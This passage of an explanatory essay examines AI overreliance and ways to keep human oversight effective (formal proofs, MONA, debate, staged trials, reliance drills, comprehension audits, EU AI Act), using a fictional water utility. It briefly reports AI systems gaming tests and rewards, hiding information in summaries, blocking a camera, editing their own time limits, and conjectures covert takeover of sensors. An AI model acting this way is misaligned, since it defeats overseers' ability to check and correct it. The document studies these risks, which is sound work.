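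That risk ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only people with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity, while everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have chosen risks that were prominent in their minds, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture. Opinion was also widely spread. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of lists, compared with the 12.5 per cent (3/24) expected for each risk if everyone had chosen at random.

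The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. The survey's broad definition of catastrophe makes this figure less alarming. It covered either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single hurricane can cause. An earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues also describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

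The low severity rank is weak evidence against Christiano's accounts. The survey covered only five years and listed related dangers, such as competition between developers and misaligned AI, separately. Competition ranked among the most severe, with an estimated 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe if nobody took further precautions. An expert who feared what Christiano describes could have rated overreliance low and counted the danger under one of those other categories.

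### Which premises have evidence?

The claims about measurement have the best support. Gao and colleagues found that optimizing a proxy too far made answers worse, the developers in the interviews often judged code by its test results, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. These findings make the early steps Christiano describes plausible, but they come from particular models and workplaces and don't show that the same thing would happen across an economy.

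The evidence is mixed on whether people's corrections will fall behind. AI systems give human checkers more work but also help them do it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for the plans that matter most. Competition and dependence are real pressures, but the historical examples cannot show that they would be strong enough to stop governments from acting against an obvious danger.

No one yet knows whether AI systems trained on short, measurable tasks will pursue those same measures over years. Researchers can test this by gradually lengthening the tasks, although the results would be hard to interpret if a system hid its behaviour. Until they run such tests, Christiano's concern and Ngo's confidence are both informed guesses.

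The last steps are conjecture. No AI system has secretly taken over the many independent sensors and records that a society uses to track events, and nobody knows whether one could do so without leaving a trace that people would understand. The claim that people could never regain control has even less support, but calling the outcome a "catastrophe" mostly depends on it. Without that claim, Christiano's accounts describe a very harmful mistake that people eventually correct.

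## What makes relying on such plans safer?

The fictional city can reduce its risk in four ways. It can ask for plans its engineers can check, limit how much depends on plans they can't check, get the engineers to check more carefully, or maintain the skills that checking requires. Checkable plans protect the city most, but they are available only for some kinds of work, so it will probably need all four.

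### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A computer can check a mathematical proof if the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program confirms that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same test whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

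On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it has not released. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, which software can check. For the rest, readers had to rely on experts. In February, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

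A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised 14 more. OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign, so a complete formal proof would have exposed the error before publication.

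A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people must still check that the statement is the one they wanted. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. A statement can also be true but useless. Suppose a city receives a proof that no water main will burst while every pressure reading is both above 5 bar and below 3 bar. The proof is valid, but no reading can meet that condition, so the proof doesn't rule out a burst in any real main.

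Checking a theorem's formal statement takes much less work than checking its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who trusts Lean can compare twelve formal statements with the claims in the text instead of checking all 249 pages. The reader still needs to know the field well enough to recognise a wrong definition.

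Software provides good evidence that formal proof prevents errors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found a few bugs in the parts that the proof did not cover but none in the proven core, even after about six years of computing time.

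Proofs like this have taken a lot of work. The 2009 proof that the core of the seL4 operating system meets its specification took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI may greatly reduce that work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says OpenAI reported that its model spent 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and another 17 formalising and verifying it.

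Proofs that are easy to produce still need human attention. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Someone must also decide which results matter and work out why they are true. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release asks AI laboratories for formal proofs where possible and for money to help mathematicians understand the results, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

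The city could ask for proof, for example, that its schedule never gives a crew two jobs at once, leaves a main uninspected for more than three years, or closes a valve faster than a set limit. It could not get proof that fewer pipes will leak, because leaks depend on soil, metal and weather, and a proof applies only to a written model of them.

### Can training reward steps that people approve in advance?

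Even when proof is impossible, developers may be able to train an AI system to make plans whose steps people understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early step for a good result that comes much later, even if nobody can see why the step helped. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

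"Myopic" means that a step gets no credit for what happens after it. "Non-myopic approval" means that an overseer looks ahead and scores the step by how useful it seems likely to be. In simplified form, the difference is:

ordinary credit for a step = reward now + later rewards

MONA credit for a step = reward now + approval now.

Suppose cancelling patrols would lower next year's count of recorded faults by 10, while repairing an old main would lower it by 4. Ordinary training on the fault count favours cancelling the patrols. Under MONA, an engineer scores both steps before anyone knows the count. If she gives the cancellation −5 because it would hide leaks, and the repair +3, training favours the repair. She must not change her scores after seeing the count, because the count would then affect training again.

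Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that a wrong program could pass them. In another, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then make decisions from the summaries. Because the reward favoured biased decisions, the model learned under ordinary training to encode the nationality in the summary. In the third, a simulated agent learned to block a camera so that it could move more boxes than its task allowed. MONA largely prevented all three strategies.

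These settings are far simpler than a city's water network. MONA also rules out any good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee, so the city might miss a schedule that would save pipes. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. If the engineer approves a whole year of jobs as one step, they could overlook cancelled patrols among the other 4,000 entries.

MONA also depends on careful approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train AI systems on the judgements of people whose oversight has already deteriorated. If the engineer approves almost everything the AI proposes, training will reward most of its bad proposals too.

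### Does debate help a weaker judge?

Another proposal is to have AI systems point out problems in each other's plans. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to win such debates. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

Debate has worked well when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge hasn't seen. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48 per cent without any help to 76 per cent, and that of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent.

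Debate helps less consistently when the judge lacks ability rather than information. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and science. Judges did better with debate than with advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, but results on other tasks were mixed. Those mixed results are more relevant to the city's engineers, who can already see the schedule and lack only the ability to assess it.

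In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain of AI systems where each one oversees a slightly stronger one. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points out of eleven. With the final system 400 points ahead of the first overseer, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in three other games. These figures depend on simple games and a fitted model, but they suggest that debate cannot make up for a large gap in ability.

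A dishonest debater can also make a long argument with a flaw that neither its opponent nor the judge can find. Researchers have proposed rules to prevent this, but their guarantees are theoretical and depend on assumptions about what the debaters can compute. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, as other AI checkers do. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

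### How can the city use a plan that it cannot check?

If the schedule remains uncheckable, the city can limit what it stands to lose by introducing it in stages. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its customers without trying it on a small group first, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company then promised staged releases. The city could stage its schedule like this:

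| Stage | What the AI schedule controls | How the city can go back |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Nothing. Engineers compare it with the old schedule. | There is nothing to undo. |
| Next year | 4 of 40 districts | Crews still know the old schedule and use it elsewhere. |
| Next two years | 20 of 40 districts, chosen at random | The other 20 still use the old schedule. |
| Afterwards | 36 districts | Four districts keep the old method in use. |

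Throughout, the city would require an inspection of every main at least once every three years, because its records contain no gaps longer than that between inspections. This limit may rule out a good schedule.

The city also needs a measure of success that the AI schedule cannot influence except by improving the pipes. The number of recorded faults is unsuitable because it depends on where the schedule sends crews. Many utilities measure the flow into each district at about three in the morning, when customers use little water and leaks make up much of the flow. Rearranging patrols would not change that figure. But if the AI system also controlled the pumps, it could reduce the flow by lowering the pressure at night, without any leaks being repaired. A separate team should therefore control the meters and keep the pressure the same during each measurement.

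The system should not be able to change its own limits. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a program the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Before the trial starts, the city should write down what result would end it. Suppose an independent crew searches 100 kilometres of main under each schedule and normally finds about 20 leaks in each. The city decides to stop if it finds at least ten more leaks under the AI schedule than under the old one. If the two schedules are equally good, chance alone would trigger this rule about 7 per cent of the time. If the AI schedule causes 50 per cent more leaks, the rule would detect the problem only about 53 per cent of the time. Searching 400 kilometres under each schedule and stopping at a difference of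 20 leaks would raise that to about 93 per cent, with slightly fewer false alarms. (These figures assume that leaks occur independently.)

A written rule makes it harder for the director who bought the system to explain away a bad result, especially if someone else applies the rule, as in medical trials. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, an independent board monitored the deaths and recommended stopping two drugs long before the trial was due to end.

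If the AI schedule is good, staging leaves half of the districts without it for more than three years. A staged trial would also miss slow damage, so the city should dig up a sample of old mains each year and measure their corrosion.

### Do people check better if they decide first?

Simple reminders to check, such as the word "Verify" that Skitka put beside each instruction, have a poor record. A stronger method is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people who used a simulated AI to help them choose healthier ingredients for pictured meals. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it.

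Overall, people who used the three forcing designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply saw suggestions with explanations. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction might remove the feature that prevents the most errors.

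Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the city's AI is right about 95 valves in 100. If deciding first helps an engineer catch two more of its five errors but makes her reject three more of its correct answers, she makes one more mistake overall. Deciding first is then worthwhile only if the errors she catches are more serious than the ones she adds.

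A less demanding method is to show people how reliable each recommendation is likely to be. This raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points in the 2026 trial with planted errors, but it works only if the reliability ratings are trustworthy. Neither method would be enough for the maintenance schedule. An engineer can decide about one valve before she sees the AI's answer, but she can't write her own plan for 4,000 jobs each time. She could still name the ten mains that worry her most and, if the AI has postponed any of them, ask why.

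### Can planted errors show who is still checking?

The city could plant errors to find out whether the engineers notice them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this during ordinary work. An organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse than what the user would have decided alone, then checks whether the user accepts it. A user who does may be relying too much on the system.

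Investigators first choose an error that is serious but not too obvious. They can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI system to give a false answer. For example, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user about a medical question, and it convincingly linked a heart sound to the wrong disorder. The investigators then assess the risks, run the drill, correct any harm, and tell the user what happened. They first warn a user who missed the error, then provide training if the problem continues.

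Drills can be dangerous if nobody stops the bad advice in time. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills during emergencies, and would never run them on live nuclear command systems. The water utility could have a supervisor block each planted instruction before it reaches a valve. Frequent drills may also damage morale, teach people to distrust good advice, or push them towards AI systems the organisation doesn't monitor.

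Drills would also help the city judge its record by showing how often operators catch harmful instructions. Suppose it plants 40 harmful valve instructions over a year and the operators catch 12, or 30 per cent. If they would notice real failures at the same rate, 1,000 apparently clean instructions put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3 per cent that would apply if they noticed every failure. With only 40 drills, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 47 per cent. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, and no one can plant an error of a kind they haven't thought of.

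Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills and illustrate them with a hypothetical medical case, but similar methods are used elsewhere. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Companies send their staff fake scam emails, which Hunter and colleagues compare to reliance drills. Such tests may measure vigilance better than they improve it. In a 2025 study of more than 19,500 employees at a California health system, Grant Ho and colleagues found that training people who fell for a fake email made them only about two percentage points less likely to fail again.

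### Can staff explain the work without AI?

An engineer might catch a planted error without understanding the rest of the plan. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits for AI companies. Independent experts would choose an important piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study it. They would then question the people responsible at short notice, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Staff could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

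The team must show that it deeply understands the design, how the software behaves and how it made its decisions. No single person has to know everything, but someone must be able to explain each important part. The auditors do not expect anyone to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows. They look for understanding that people had when they approved the work, so studying hard the night before the audit should not be enough.

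If the team fails, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole department can have its right to release systems suspended and be forced to withdraw earlier ones. Staff can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

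1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number. That many would almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but 17 passes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 16 per cent.

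The main weakness of comprehension audits, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have no record of use. The grading rules need trials, and few independent organisations have enough expertise to conduct the audits. Those that do may depend on the company for money or access. The best supporting evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite. In it, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking and showed less automation bias.

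A team can explain a mistaken design well, so understanding does not guarantee that the work is sound. The water utility would almost certainly fail an audit of its engineers' understanding, because none of them can explain why the AI's order of jobs should reduce faults. The audit would still be useful if failing it stopped the city from extending the schedule to more districts.

### How much practice do US rules require?

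Audits and drills can reveal that people have lost a skill, but people need practice to keep it. US regulators require recent practice in some jobs where a person may have to take over from a machine. Gan and Gan describe two such rules.

| Job | Minimum practice | What else the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor operator | Seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter | An operating test every year, and annual practice of specified abnormal events |
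| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and three landings in that type of aircraft within the previous 90 days | Regular proficiency checks |

A reactor operator must work at least 56 or 60 hours a quarter to keep an active licence, so someone who mostly does other work can still keep one. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming normal duty.

A minimum number of hours or landings is easy to enforce, but it does not guarantee the right kind of practice. Three landings may do little to help a pilot recognise a failed instrument, one of the weaker skills in Casner's simulator study. Regulators may also not know how much manual practice people get. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often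 they did. The annual tests for reactor operators are a better safeguard because they measure performance. Practising abnormal events also helps, because such events may never arise on an ordinary shift.

The water utility could require each of its six planners to schedule one district without AI for a week every quarter. That would take 24 weeks a year, about half of a full-time job. Each year, with the automated checker switched off, the planners would also look for errors planted in a schedule. Anyone who missed too many would work under supervision before approving AI schedules again. If the checker failed before the planners had regained their skill, they could temporarily treat more jobs as suspicious. In Gan and Gan's model, raising the accepted rate of false alarms on sound work from 5 to 20 per cent increases the least practised organisation's detection rate from 21.5 to 50.6 per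 cent.

### What will the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. If the fictional city were in the EU, a system that monitored for dangerous pressure would probably count as high-risk, but one that only scheduled maintenance might not.

| | Article 14 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
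| Who must act | The company that provides the system | The organisation that uses it |
| Main duty on oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| What it leaves open | How often overseers must catch an error | How they keep their competence while AI does the routine work |

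These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that came into force in July delayed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Unlike the US rules for reactor operators, the Act doesn't require overseers to do a minimum amount of practice or take regular tests. This is partly because it covers many different jobs, from recruitment to border control, and no single number of hours would suit them all. But the Act could require each organisation to set its own target and test whether its overseers meet it. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how to verify that people could cope if an automated component became unavailable.

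Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an AI system can do, can see what it is doing, and have control over it. A stop button is of little use to an engineer who can't tell when to press it. Articles 14 and 26 address each of these conditions, but an organisation could train its staff, give them a stop button and keep good records without finding out whether those staff would notice a bad instruction.

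### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, because they often follow wrong advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. That person then takes the blame, while the agency and its supplier escape responsibility.

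Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before they use it. An agency would first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that people can oversee that system effectively. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it.

The experiments on overreliance support Green's doubts about human oversight. But people in the first Wharton experiment still rejected about a fifth of the wrong answers they consulted, and human checks can be valuable when errors would be serious. Green's criticism is strongest where a rule requires someone to be present but nobody measures what that person catches. Reliance drills could measure this if they work as intended. For example, the city might have to show that its operators catch 80 per cent of planted errors before it lets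 the AI system control valves. If they caught only 30 per cent, the city would need another safeguard, such as a mechanical limit on how fast a valve can close.

Public review also works only if reviewers receive the unfavourable evidence. The Robodebt proposal that went to the Australian cabinet left out the legal advice against the scheme. So in the city's case, someone independent of both the vendor and the director who wants the system should run the tests and publish the results, including the errors that the operators missed.
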